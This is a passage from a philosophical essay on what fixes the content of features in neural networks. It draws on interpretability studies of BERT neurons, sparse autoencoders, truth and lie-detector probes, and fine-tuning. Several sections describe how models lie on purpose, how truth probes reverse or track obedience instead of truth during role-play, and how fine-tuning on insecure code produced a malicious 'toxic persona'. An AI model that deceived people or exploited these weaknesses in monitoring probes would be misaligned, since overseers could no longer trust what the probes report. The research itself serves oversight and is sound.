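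They also describe a safety system whose output, "safe" or "unsafe", is about the place where it is run. In Oslo, "safe" means that it is safe to go out in Oslo, and in Stockholm the same output means that it is safe to go out in Stockholm. This suggests that training and deployment could each fix part of the content. Training could determine that unit 7 is about dogs, and deployment could determine which place it is about, so a copy in another garden would represent a dog there. Representing the fox as a dog would still be an error in either garden.

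The table below compares what each account implies when a fox activates unit 7. The training-based column assumes, despite the objections, that training on dogs was enough to give the unit the content "dog". The disposition-based column holds the weights fixed and counts foxes as near, and the use-based column depends on what people want from the system. The externalist column extends Cappelen and Dever's account from the output to the unit, which they don't do, and its last entry is inferred from their view of training.

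| Case | Training-based | Disposition-based | Use-based | Externalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted input: a fox at the original cat door | "Dog": wrong | "Dog or fox": right | "Not a cat": right | "Dog": wrong |
| Repurposed network: a fox in the hen house | "Dog": wrong | "Dog or fox": right | "Fox": right | Open until speakers settle it |
| Copied network: a fox at another cat door | "Dog": wrong | "Dog or fox": right | "Not a cat": right | "Dog", if copying preserves reference: wrong |
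| Chance duplicate: a fox at a door with the random file | No content: neither | "Dog or fox": right | "Not a cat": right | No content from training: neither, unless speakers supply one |

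## Features that read differently across datasets and conversations

Suppose an engineer who doesn't know about the cat door wants to find out what unit 7 responds to. She runs 10,000 photographs from a wildlife camera through the network and looks at the twenty that activate the unit most. No dogs live near the camera, so all twenty show foxes, and she labels the unit "fox detector". Her photographs explain her label but not what the unit represents, because they weren't used to train the network and will never appear at the door.

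An interpreter's data are therefore separate from training, deployment and the wider world. If training, the unit's dispositions or its users fix unit 7's content, the engineer's choice of photographs doesn't affect that content. The photographs determine only her interpretation of the unit, which can be wrong.

With a probe, the interpreter's data matter in a second way. A linear probe computes a score from the list of activations h:

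$$\phi = w \cdot h + b$$

Here w holds one number for each activation and b is a constant. A fitting program chooses both so that the score is high for examples with the property and low for the rest. The numbers in w define a direction, so a fitted probe picks out a feature. The direction was already there, because fitting a probe doesn't change the network's weights. When the engineer studied unit 7, her data affected only the label. If she had fitted a probe, the data would also have determined which of countless directions she labelled.

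### One neuron, three collections of sentences

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about what a song meant, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from online novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

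To see how often neurons show different patterns in different datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues gathered 624,712 sentences from four sources and gave them to annotators in sets of ten. Each set contained the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

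The figure for random directions is the most worrying. Nothing in training favoured any particular random direction, so on accounts like Dretske's or Shea's it has no function and presumably no content. Yet the sentences that most strongly activated random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations and form clusters, and each source of text occupies its own region. For any direction, the sentences in a dataset that activate it most strongly tend to come from the same cluster, so they resemble one another. In another dataset, the top sentences come from a different cluster. Bolukbasi and colleagues also think that annotators sometimes saw patterns that weren't there.

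Some neurons do seem to track the same thing in every collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, divided it into five groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, but if the order of the groups were random, only about one pair in a hundred million would. They distinguish these global concepts from "dataset-level" ones, where a direction in activation space is meaningful only for text of a certain kind.

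*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that some neurons may avoid this problem. It studies neurons that help to predict one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. It also uses prompts from at least two parts of a large and varied collection of text. According to the paper, the same illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation in only one kind of text.

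### Features that a second network finds

Many researchers now look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. It learns from the activations that some collection of text produces, so its results depend on that collection. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, no method of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the collection unless it makes further assumptions. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a network has a direction d₁ for wolves and a direction d₂ for snow, and that in the interpreter's data both are always active with the same strength z. Then

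$$h = z\,d_1 + z\,d_2 = z\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

The single direction d₁ + d₂ reproduces the activations exactly with one active entry instead of two, so a method that penalises active entries will select it. The interpreter then reports a feature for wolves on snow, even if the network was trained on many examples of wolves without snow and its later layers use d₁ and d₂ separately.

Autoencoders can also learn different features from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from Meta's language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them were shared. They conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way to break activations down rather than an inventory of the features the model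 uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this instability less alarming. The features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the text, while the unstable ones respond mainly to rare details of wording. Even the unstable ones reflect structure that recurs across runs. Two runs may find the same plane within the activations but use different axes for it. In that case, the plane may represent something definite while an individual axis does not, because nothing in the network favours that axis over its neighbours.

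### A truth probe during a conversation

Bolukbasi and colleagues' reading of a neuron changed only when they used a different collection of text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a comparable change within single conversations. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They balanced questions whose correct answer is "yes" with questions whose correct answer is "no", because otherwise a probe could have done well just by detecting the word "yes".

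The model received each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and Lampinen and colleagues recorded its activations as it processed the answer. They used 90% of the questions to fit a logistic regression, a probe of the kind described above, that separated factual from non-factual answers. To summarise how well it separated the answers in a set of n questions, they computed a margin M:

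$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( s_i^{\text{true}} - s_i^{\text{false}} \right)$$

The two terms in brackets are the probe's scores for the true and false answers to question i. If "No", the true answer to the question about sound, scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. The constant b cancels out, so each question contributes w · (h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for its true and false answers. A conversation that shifted both activations equally would leave the margin unchanged. When the margin turns negative, the difference between true and false answers has mostly reversed along the probe's direction.

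A simple prompt was enough to do this. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, one of which places America's largest companies in Antarctica. After this exchange, the margin on science questions was negative. Lampinen and colleagues saw that their probe might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore refitted it on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day exchange, labelling the answers by their truth in both cases. The new probe had to separate true from false answers regardless of which the model was supposed to give.

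They then replayed two conversations to the model. In one, published by other researchers, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions, but in both conversations it turned negative for questions on the topic being discussed, such as whether the model experiences qualia (conscious sensations). The stable generic margin is less surprising because Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to probe partly by how well it handled generic questions during these conversations. But generic questions also kept a higher margin than topical ones at every other layer where the probe worked.

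The model's answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy on generic science questions fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation. On questions about consciousness it fell from 86% to 36%, and on questions about chakras from 78% to 0%.

Gemma had not written its side of either conversation, so having the text in its context was enough to change the margin. Lampinen and colleagues got a similar result when they held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as each side spoke. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras moved the margin part of the way back. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the user had asked for, hardly changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed it somewhat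 more, but still much less than the conversations did, even though the character had the same name as the model. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's activations follow the role it is playing, and that its knowledge has not fundamentally changed.

They also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations to change its behavior. The answer has already been given by the time the model processes the word "Yes", so they used another direction, fitted one token earlier, that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Adding this direction in an empty context made "yes" more likely. After the conversation about chakras, it made "yes" less likely, but after the conversation about consciousness it still made "yes" more likely. This is a serious problem for controlling models by steering. It is only indirect evidence about the truth probe, which used a different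 direction at a different point in the text.

### Words rearranged by their context

Context can reorganise much more than a single score. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then moved from word to neighbouring word at random and gave the resulting sequence to Llama 3.1 8B, which had to predict the next word. To measure whether neighbours on the grid had similar activations, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy. Apart from a constant factor, it is

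$$E = \sum_{\text{linked pairs } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where h with a subscript is the average activation for a word. Suppose that "car" is next to both "apple" and "bird", and that along one dimension the three words have the values 5, 0 and 1. The energy is then 25 + 16 = 41. If the context moves "car" to 0.5, the energy falls to 0.5. (Giving every word the same activations would reduce it to zero, but the energy in the experiment never got that low.)

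As the sequence grew, the energy fell, and soon afterwards the model's predictions improved sharply. A plot of the two dimensions along which the words varied most came to look like the grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as expected of two fruits. In a later layer they were on opposite sides, because that was how they were placed on the ring.

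Days of the week behaved differently. Llama already arranges them in a circle, and when Park and colleagues put them on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual circle stayed in the two main dimensions. The scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth, and with enough context the model still predicted well. So new structure does not always replace the old, and a probe restricted to the main dimensions would have missed the change.

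A new arrangement doesn't necessarily mean new content either. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds that models often can't flexibly use what they have learned this way. If a feature's content depends on how the network uses it, the position of "apple" on a grid may have content when the model predicts the next word in the sequence, but little or none when it does other tasks.

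### Three readings of a reversed score

During the conversation about chakras, false answers began to score higher on the direction than true ones. On one reading, the direction still represents truth, but it misrepresents the false answers as true because the channel conditions under which it indicates truth no longer hold. On another, the conversation has changed the direction's content.

The remaining possibility is that the direction always represented something other than truth, which coincided with truth in the fitting data but not in the conversation. An obvious candidate is what the speaker believes. In an empty context the speaker is the ordinary assistant, whose opinions are mostly correct. On opposite day the speaker is arguably still that assistant, playing a game, and it doesn't believe that the Earth is larger than the sun. If so, refitting the probe would have separated truth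 from the expected answer, but not from the speaker's opinion.

| Reading | Answers that the character wouldn't dispute | Raising an answer's score during the role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, failed channel | Safe only if the failure is limited to the topic | The network treats the answer as true, as before |
| New content | Reversed too | The effect differs from the effect in an empty context |
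| Never truth, but the speaker's opinion | Unaffected | The network treats the answer as the character's view |

The generic questions count against the idea that the content changed. If the direction had come to mean "false" during the conversation, true answers about sound in space should have scored low as well, and they didn't. These questions served as a check that the probe still worked halfway through. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports a more systematic check of this kind, using probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Average scores drifted over ten turns, but in turns 2 to 10 the probes still separated models told to be at one extreme from models told to be at the other, in all 32 combinations of model and concept. So a drifting score isn't by itself evidence that a direction has changed its meaning.

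One could instead say that the direction means "true in the current setting", much as the output "safe" in Cappelen and Dever's example is about whichever city the system runs in. The direction would then represent different things in different settings but keep the same general role. This proposal is hard to distinguish from the speaker's-opinion proposal, and part of the remaining disagreement may be about what to call a change of content.

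Lampinen and colleagues found that the margin reversed rather than becoming erratic, and in the debate it followed whoever was speaking. A channel that failed on only one topic could give erratic scores there, as a voltmeter may be accurate below 100 volts and erratic above it. One can describe each reversal as a new failure, but a single content that follows the speaker explains them all.

If a false answer registered as true, we would also expect the model to defend it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters, including Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. They had the model assert such a claim and then told it that many experts disagreed. Even after some further training on a character, it defended the claim only 14% of the time, and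 it often backed down while staying in character.

However, the scores from Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probe hardly changed when they only prompted the model to play a character, so they did not observe the reversal that needs explaining. They read the scores from statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read them from the model's own answers. Sturgeon and colleagues report, though, that moving the statements made no significant difference. The two studies also used different models, conversation lengths and data to fit the probes. If the probes picked out different directions, the results may conflict less than they seem to.

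### Probes that tracked something else

There is direct evidence that a truth probe can measure the wrong thing. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a truth probe fitted on those cases is also a prescribed-answer probe. With rivals they are always opposite, and therefore

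$$\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

for any probe fitted only on allies. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and it answered every rival falsely. At the last layer, the ally-fitted probe had an AUC of 0.006 for truth with rivals, which makes it an almost perfect detector of the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. So the true bit was still recoverable, although the first probe seemed to show that the model had stopped representing it.

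The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the better mixture. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may simply have found a copy of it. Recovering the bit also doesn't show that the network uses it. Adding the second probe's direction to Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, come closer to role-play. They prompted three models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and then placed a true and a false answer to the same question after the same prompt. The prompt alone could therefore not reveal which answer was true. They compared eight earlier probes, which differed mainly in their fitting data. One had an AUC of 0.90 when true answers came from the ordinary assistant and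 false ones from a character, but only 0.33 when both followed the character's prompt.

A further test separated truth from obedience. For example, the instruction asked for an answer in square brackets, but the true answer was in round brackets and a false one was in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, and the exception did worse than chance in two of the four other comparisons. So the probes seem to have tracked obedience at least as much as truth. Von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a probe on plain facts together with questions that the model was told to answer falsely. Its AUC was 0.976 with the characters on Llama 3.3 70B and never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models, including Gemma 3 27B.

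This makes it likely that Gemma has a direction that follows the facts even when the model plays someone who denies them. It doesn't show that Lampinen and colleagues' direction followed the speaker's opinion. One of von Klinski and colleagues' tests describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. Several of the probes that failed on obedience passed this test perfectly, so they weren't just tracking the character's stated beliefs.

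It is unclear why this probe did not reverse when the one from Lampinen and colleagues did. Orders to answer falsely are much like opposite day, which Lampinen and colleagues included in their fitting data. The results could differ because one study used whole conversations and the other used single questions after a short prompt, or because they read the activations at different tokens. The topic could also matter, because whether "Do you experience qualia?" has a true answer depends on who "you" is, and in a role-play that may be the character.

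A first step would be to run both probes, unchanged, on the same long conversations, in which a character rejects some generic facts and accepts others. If Lampinen and colleagues' direction follows the speaker's opinion, its score should reverse for exactly the facts the character rejects. If unusual conversations disrupt the channel, the reversals should depend on how unusual the conversation is and match the character's opinions less closely.

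That would still not show how the network uses each direction. To find out, one could swap the values along a direction between a true and a false answer, then ask the model to defend the answer in character and, separately, to do a calculation outside the role that depends on it. If the direction represents truth, the swap should affect both tasks as it does without role-play. If it represents the character's opinion, the swap should affect the defence but not the calculation. If the conversation has given the direction new content, the same swap should have a different effect before and after the conversation, even on facts the character accepts.

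## What happens to content when the network is trained further

Suppose the farmer with the hen house trains the cat door's network further. He labels his own pictures of foxes 1 and those of hens 0, and runs gradient descent on the former "dog" score, which now sets off his alarm. Unit 7 already responds to foxes, which helps the alarm detect them, so training preserves that response. None of his pictures show dogs. If the original training gave unit 7 the content "dog", the unit presumably still had that content when he began. It would be odd to say it still has that content after ten million more updates on foxes, yet no single update seems to be the one that changed it.

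### Oscar moves to Twin Earth

Philosophers have argued about a similar case since the late 1980s. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, secret agents move a man called Oscar in his sleep to Twin Earth, where the liquid in the taps is XYZ. He doesn't notice the change. At first his word "water" still refers to the water on Earth. But he keeps using it in front of XYZ and in conversation with people who mean XYZ by it, and externalists think that in time his word and his thoughts come to be about XYZ. This is called slow switching. Mulnix explains in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching* that Tyler Burge's version requires a person to stay in one place long enough for the thoughts to change, so someone who shuttles back and forth quickly keeps the old ones.

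Burge and Paul Boghossian mainly wanted to know whether Oscar knows what he is thinking. Burge thinks he does, because the judgement "I am thinking that water is wet" includes the thought it is about, whichever liquid "water" refers to. Boghossian replies by supposing that Oscar knew before the move that he was thinking about water, and has forgotten nothing since. After the switch in content, Oscar no longer has thoughts about water, so he can't now know that he was thinking about it. If he has forgotten nothing and doesn't know it now, it seems that he never knew it.

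In networks too, a feature's content can change without a change in its activations. If the same picture of a fox produces the same activation before and after the farmer's training, we can't tell from a record of activations whether the content changed.

It is also unclear which concepts Oscar ends up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* lists several possibilities. The new concept may replace the old one, or he may keep both, using the old one for childhood memories and the new one to order a glass of water. He may acquire a single concept that covers both liquids, or there may be no fact about which concept he is using.

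Having both contents side by side seems the least likely outcome for unit 7. Oscar's memories are connected to Earth and his orders to the waiter are connected to Twin Earth, which distinguishes the two uses. But unit 7 has one activation, and later layers treat it the same way whatever caused it. A content in between "dog" and "fox" would have to be "dog or fox", or nothing definite. A language model is a better candidate for keeping two contents, because its later layers also receive information about the kind of text it is processing and could use one feature differently in a novel and in a chat.

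### How long a switch takes

Mandik (2010), in *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown*, asks externalists what determines how fast content switches. He imagines Slow Earth, a version of Twin Earth where nearly everything takes a hundred times longer. If a switch takes a year on Twin Earth, it would seem to take a hundred Earth years on Slow Earth, or one Slow Earth year. His argument concerns thoughts about time. If Oscar moves to Slow Earth, the content of his word "hour" should also switch, and Mandik argues that an externalist who accepts that the switch takes longer there ends up with a contradictory account of what such thoughts depend on.

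The number of hours spent on further training can't be what matters to a feature's content, because a slower computer that runs the same updates produces the same weights. The number of updates is a better measure of time, but an imperfect one, because one large update can produce nearly the same weights as many small ones.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Heal thinks the switch in content is messier than most externalists admit. In his first few days on Twin Earth, Oscar would explain "water" by listing samples from both planets, such as what he bathed in last week, what is in this glass and what he skated on last winter. She suggests that a word for a natural kind depends on remembered samples that set the standard for everything else. The switch is complete when samples from the new place set that standard instead.

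This replaces a length of time with a change in how the word works, which seems right. But it is hard to apply to unit 7, which stores no samples for comparison. The nearest equivalent is the labelled set that the program uses to compute corrections, and the farmer replaced all of that on the first day. Sanford Goldberg proposes interpreting Oscar by his current surroundings unless there is a reason not to, such as a very recent move or an intention to report an event on Earth. He also gives weight to whether Oscar would reject the new interpretation if told about the move. A feature can't reject an interpretation, so only the default and the exception for recent moves are left for unit 7, and we still need to explain what counts as "recent".

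### A million updates and then n more

Suppose the original training consisted of a million updates on dogs and cats, and the farmer then runs n updates on foxes and hens. The most obvious rule is that whichever training had more updates fixes the content. On this rule, unit 7 represents dogs until n passes a million, and foxes from then on.

This date seems arbitrary. The weights are practically the same after update 999,999 as after update 1,000,001. If the original program used 100 pictures per update and the farmer's uses 1,000, then foxes and hens outnumber dogs and cats after only 100,000 updates, so the date depends on whether one counts updates or pictures. Suppose also that the makers could have stopped after 200,000 updates, because the weights hardly changed after that. The same 500,000 updates on foxes would then have been enough for a switch, but in the actual network the switch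 is still 500,000 updates away. The extra 800,000 updates on dogs delay the switch by 800,000 updates, even though they had almost no effect on the unit.

One can instead ask what now explains why the network still has the feature. Suppose the farmer's program shrinks weights by one part in 100,000 per update, so that a connection that nothing supports slowly fades, and let w₀ be the weight of unit 7's connection to the score when he starts. After n updates, 0.99999ⁿ w₀ is left of it. If corrections on the farmer's pictures keep the weight at its old level, the share of it that they supply is

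$$1 - 0.99999^{\,n}$$

Foxes account for 1% of the connection's strength after 1,000 updates, 50% after about 69,000, 63% after 100,000 and over 99.99% after a million. By the time the majority rule allows a switch, they have accounted for nearly all of it for a long time. If the program shrank weights by 1% per update, foxes would account for half the strength after 69 updates.

The halfway point is no sharper a boundary than any other, but how quickly the connection would disappear without support is an empirical fact. One can test this by starting from the same weights and running the same number of updates on hens alone. Hens don't activate unit 7, so they produce no corrections to its connection. If the connection fades in this run but lasts in the run with foxes, the foxes explain why it lasted, but not if it lasts equally well in both.

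This way of thinking comes from the philosophy of biology. Artiga notes that most teleosemantic theories define a trait's function as the effect that explains its selection in the recent past, citing a 1994 paper by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. On Godfrey-Smith's "modern-history" view, a function is what explains why selection has recently maintained a trait. Vestigial traits partly motivate this view. If all past selection counted equally, the wings of a bird whose ancestors stopped flying long ago might still have the function of flight. The definition that Garson and Papineau use is not limited to recent selection, so for them both periods of training would seem to matter.

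The modern-history view has trouble with traits that selection has not recently had to maintain. *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function (2002)* points out that a trait may have lasted because there were no variants for selection to remove, or because selection favoured it for some other effect. It proposes that continuing usefulness should matter instead. A connection in a network can also easily last without training having to maintain it. If the network already gets the farmer's pictures right, there is almost no error to correct, and if his program also doesn't shrink weights, nothing disturbs unit 7's connection. On the modern-history view, the farmer's training gives the connection no function, and its old function becomes less recent as training continues. The connection would still be useful for catching foxes throughout, so an account based on usefulness handles this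 version better.

Unit 7 became a detector because of dogs, though foxes may now be what maintains its connection. Its content should therefore stay "dog" if content is meant to explain how the unit came to exist, and change to "fox" if it is meant to explain why the unit is still there. Shea (2003) argues in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, an early work on networks of this kind, that the circumstances in which a network developed partly determine what its states represent. That doesn't settle the matter, because the farmer's training can count as further development. If we ascribe content to explain what the network does now, the cause that maintains the connection seems the better choice.

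### Where learning is heading

Both answers depend on the feature's past. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, instead considers where learning would take a representation next. He starts with a dilemma for Dretske. Learners rarely become the perfect indicators that Dretske's strict account requires, but if weaker correlations are enough, there are several candidates for a state's content.

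Buckner's solution relies on the learner's own ability to detect and correct errors. Roughly, a representation's content in an environment is the property it would very probably come to track better there if error correction changed it at all. The representation can be wrong now because what it responds to may differ from that property.

His mechanism is a network that predicts its own next input, and his example is Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus. The network compares each prediction with the input that arrives and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input, so it can't memorise everything. Training therefore makes the middle layer respond more similarly to inputs that predict the same things and less similarly to inputs that predict different things. Over time the network settles on groups of properties that reliably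 occur together, which for an animal are often natural kinds. Suppose an animal's "duck" state becomes active in front of a plastic decoy. The animal expects quacking and feathers, neither arrives, and the mismatch leads it to give quacking more weight. Repeated corrections make the state respond more to ducks and less to decoys, so the state was about ducks even when the decoy activated it.

Buckner also describes his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. On a strict account of learning, she had no concept of cats and made no mistake, because she had never been able to tell tigers from cats. Buckner thinks she was mistaken, because she was already on course to tell them apart. His view is attractive because it also explains how unit 7's response to a fox can be an error, even though the unit has never been able to exclude foxes, provided that further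 learning would have stopped it from responding to them.

Buckner's evidence is an experiment he ran with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber on ravens, which hide food and guard it when a rival is watching. The ravens learned to look through a peephole at food that a person was hiding. Later they hid food while the researchers played recordings of another raven behind a covered window. They behaved as they did when they could see a rival, but only when the peephole was open. They had never hidden food near a peephole before, and they couldn't see a rival's gaze. Buckner concludes that the ravens represented seeing, even before they learned about peepholes, when their internal state still tracked only the direction of a rival's gaze.

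The experiment supports the claim about seeing fairly well, though he acknowledges that some sceptics remain unconvinced. The claim about the earlier state has much weaker support. A supporter of the modern-history view could say that the ravens' state was about gaze until they encountered peepholes, and then changed. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in the test, provided we also assume that the ravens were disposed to learn in this way.

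Buckner responds to the objection that his theory has future events fix present content by acting backwards in time. He replies that the animal finds each error by comparing a present prediction with a present input, and doesn't need to know where its learning will end. He also denies that every correction counts as right just because it happened, since a bad one leads to more errors, which tend to undo it. On his theory, content can change when an unlikely series of corrections moves a representation towards a different property, and a representation halfway between cats and tigers may split in two.

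### Weights that nobody will change again

The network in the original cat door will never learn anything more. Buckner doesn't discuss such a network, but he discusses frogs, which by most accounts keep snapping at pellets however often the pellets turn out not to be flies. He says a frog's state has none of the forward-looking content his theory describes. It may have a simpler kind, which comes from natural selection or basic conditioning and stays closer to what the frog can tell apart. By the same reasoning, a network with permanently frozen weights has no forward-looking content. Unit 7 could represent at most something like a dog-shaped pattern, and its response to the fox would not be an error.

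Buckner requires the system to be able to correct itself, so a feature doesn't meet the definition just because it would change in some definite way if someone with the file started a training program. The frog would also improve if somebody rewired its brain, but it wouldn't be correcting itself. If the training program counts as part of the network, two identical files can differ in content. A file on a server that updates it every night has forward-looking content, while the same file in a door that never updates it doesn't, although every activation matches. The features of the file on the server would also lose that content as soon as the owner cancelled the updates for good.

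Unit 7 fits the theory poorly in two other ways. Buckner ascribes content to whole animals, but a unit is only part of a system. He also sets aside networks that learn from labels, because whoever supplies the labels has already decided what counts as an error. This applies to unit 7, since the choice of labels determines whether training on foxes would weaken its response to them. A language model, which learns to predict text, fits the theory much better.

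Deciding which environment to use is harder. Buckner relates content to the environment in which the learner would be corrected. An animal usually has only one, but a network's owner can choose the next training set. At the hen house, further training would improve unit 7's response to foxes from the first update, so a theory like Buckner's gives the unit the content "fox" as soon as the farmer has chosen his pictures. If the farmer then collected pictures of dogs instead, the content would change back before the program had run.

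The table lists these answers. The entries for retention use the shrinking rate of one in 100,000. The last row applies Buckner's idea to labelled training, though he doesn't apply it that way himself.

| What fixes unit 7's content | After 1,000 fox updates | After 100,000 | After 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original learning period | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| The majority of updates | Dog | Dog | Fox |
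| What now explains its retention | Dog | Mixed, mostly fox | Fox |
| What it responds to now | Dog or fox | Dog or fox | Dog or fox |
| Where further training leads | Fox | Fox | Fox |

### Features before and after fine-tuning

Unit 7 is easy to follow through training because it has a fixed place in the network, but a direction in a language model's activations has to be found again after each change. Buckner treats a representation as the same one if it is the closest match to what was there before the revision. That works for a single small change, but a direction that turns one degree at a time is at right angles to its starting point after 90 changes, even though each match was almost perfect.

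Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared two versions of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, one before and one after the fine-tuning that made it a chat assistant. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from both models at once. It reads the activations that the same text produces in each model and computes one list of feature strengths f. It then has to rebuild both sets of activations from that list:

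$$h_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h_{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature has a direction in each model. If its direction in the base model has zero length, the feature seems to be new.

Of roughly 74,000 features, about 3,200 looked new in this sense. Minder and colleagues found that many of these were already in the base model. The usual crosscoder is trained with a penalty on the length of each direction, which can erase a weak one. Suppose a feature with strength 1 contributes 0.2 to the base model's activations, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of length. Keeping a direction of length 0.2 gives no error but adds a penalty of 0.10. Dropping it gives a squared error of 0.04 and no penalty, so the crosscoder drops it. The crosscoder may also split one shared feature into two, because the penalty for two separate directions is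 the same as for a matched pair. These problems largely disappeared with a different penalty. The features that still looked specific to chat included several connected with refusing requests, one for false information and one for personal questions about the model.

For the features that both models share, this is evidence that the directions survived fine-tuning. It is weak evidence about how strongly text activates those features in each model, because the crosscoder computes a single strength from both models and so can't easily show a difference between them. It also doesn't show whether later layers still use a shared direction in the same way. A really new feature raises fewer difficulties for theories on which training data fixes content. The network learned it entirely during fine-tuning, so the original-training, majority and retention accounts all imply that the fine-tuning data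 fixes its content.

A study by OpenAI researchers comes closer to the farmer's case. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of about 2.1 million features, trained on the model's activations from before any of this fine-tuning. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. Then they steered the model with these features to see which affected its behaviour.

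The strongest feature was one the researchers called "toxic persona". In ordinary training text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. After fine-tuning, it became more active on the researchers' test questions. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced such answers. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

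Fine-tuning changed the feature's responses, since the same questions now activated it more. Its use seems to have stayed much the same, because steering along its direction already produced malicious text in the original model. But the steering results don't show that every later layer uses the feature exactly as before. And because the autoencoder was trained on the original model, it could have missed a new direction that also mattered.

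If pre-training fixed the content, the feature still represents something like "a villain is speaking". It needn't be wrong when it is active on a harmless question, because the fine-tuned model often does go on to give a villainous answer. A majority count gives the same content, since a short fine-tuning run is tiny compared with pre-training. The modern-history view probably does too, because a direction established in pre-training would very likely have survived such a short run on any text. The bad advice therefore explains why the feature became more active, but not why the model still has it. One could test this by fine-tuning for equally long on neutral text and checking whether the direction fades. An account based on present responses implies that the content has broadened to include some ordinary requests for advice.

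Further training poses the most trouble for Buckner's theory. After a few hundred harmless examples, the model no longer behaved like a villain, which suggests that the feature's response to ordinary questions was an error that further training would correct. But training on more bad advice would presumably have strengthened the same response. Both kinds of further training start from the same weights, and which is more likely depends on what the engineers plan to do next.
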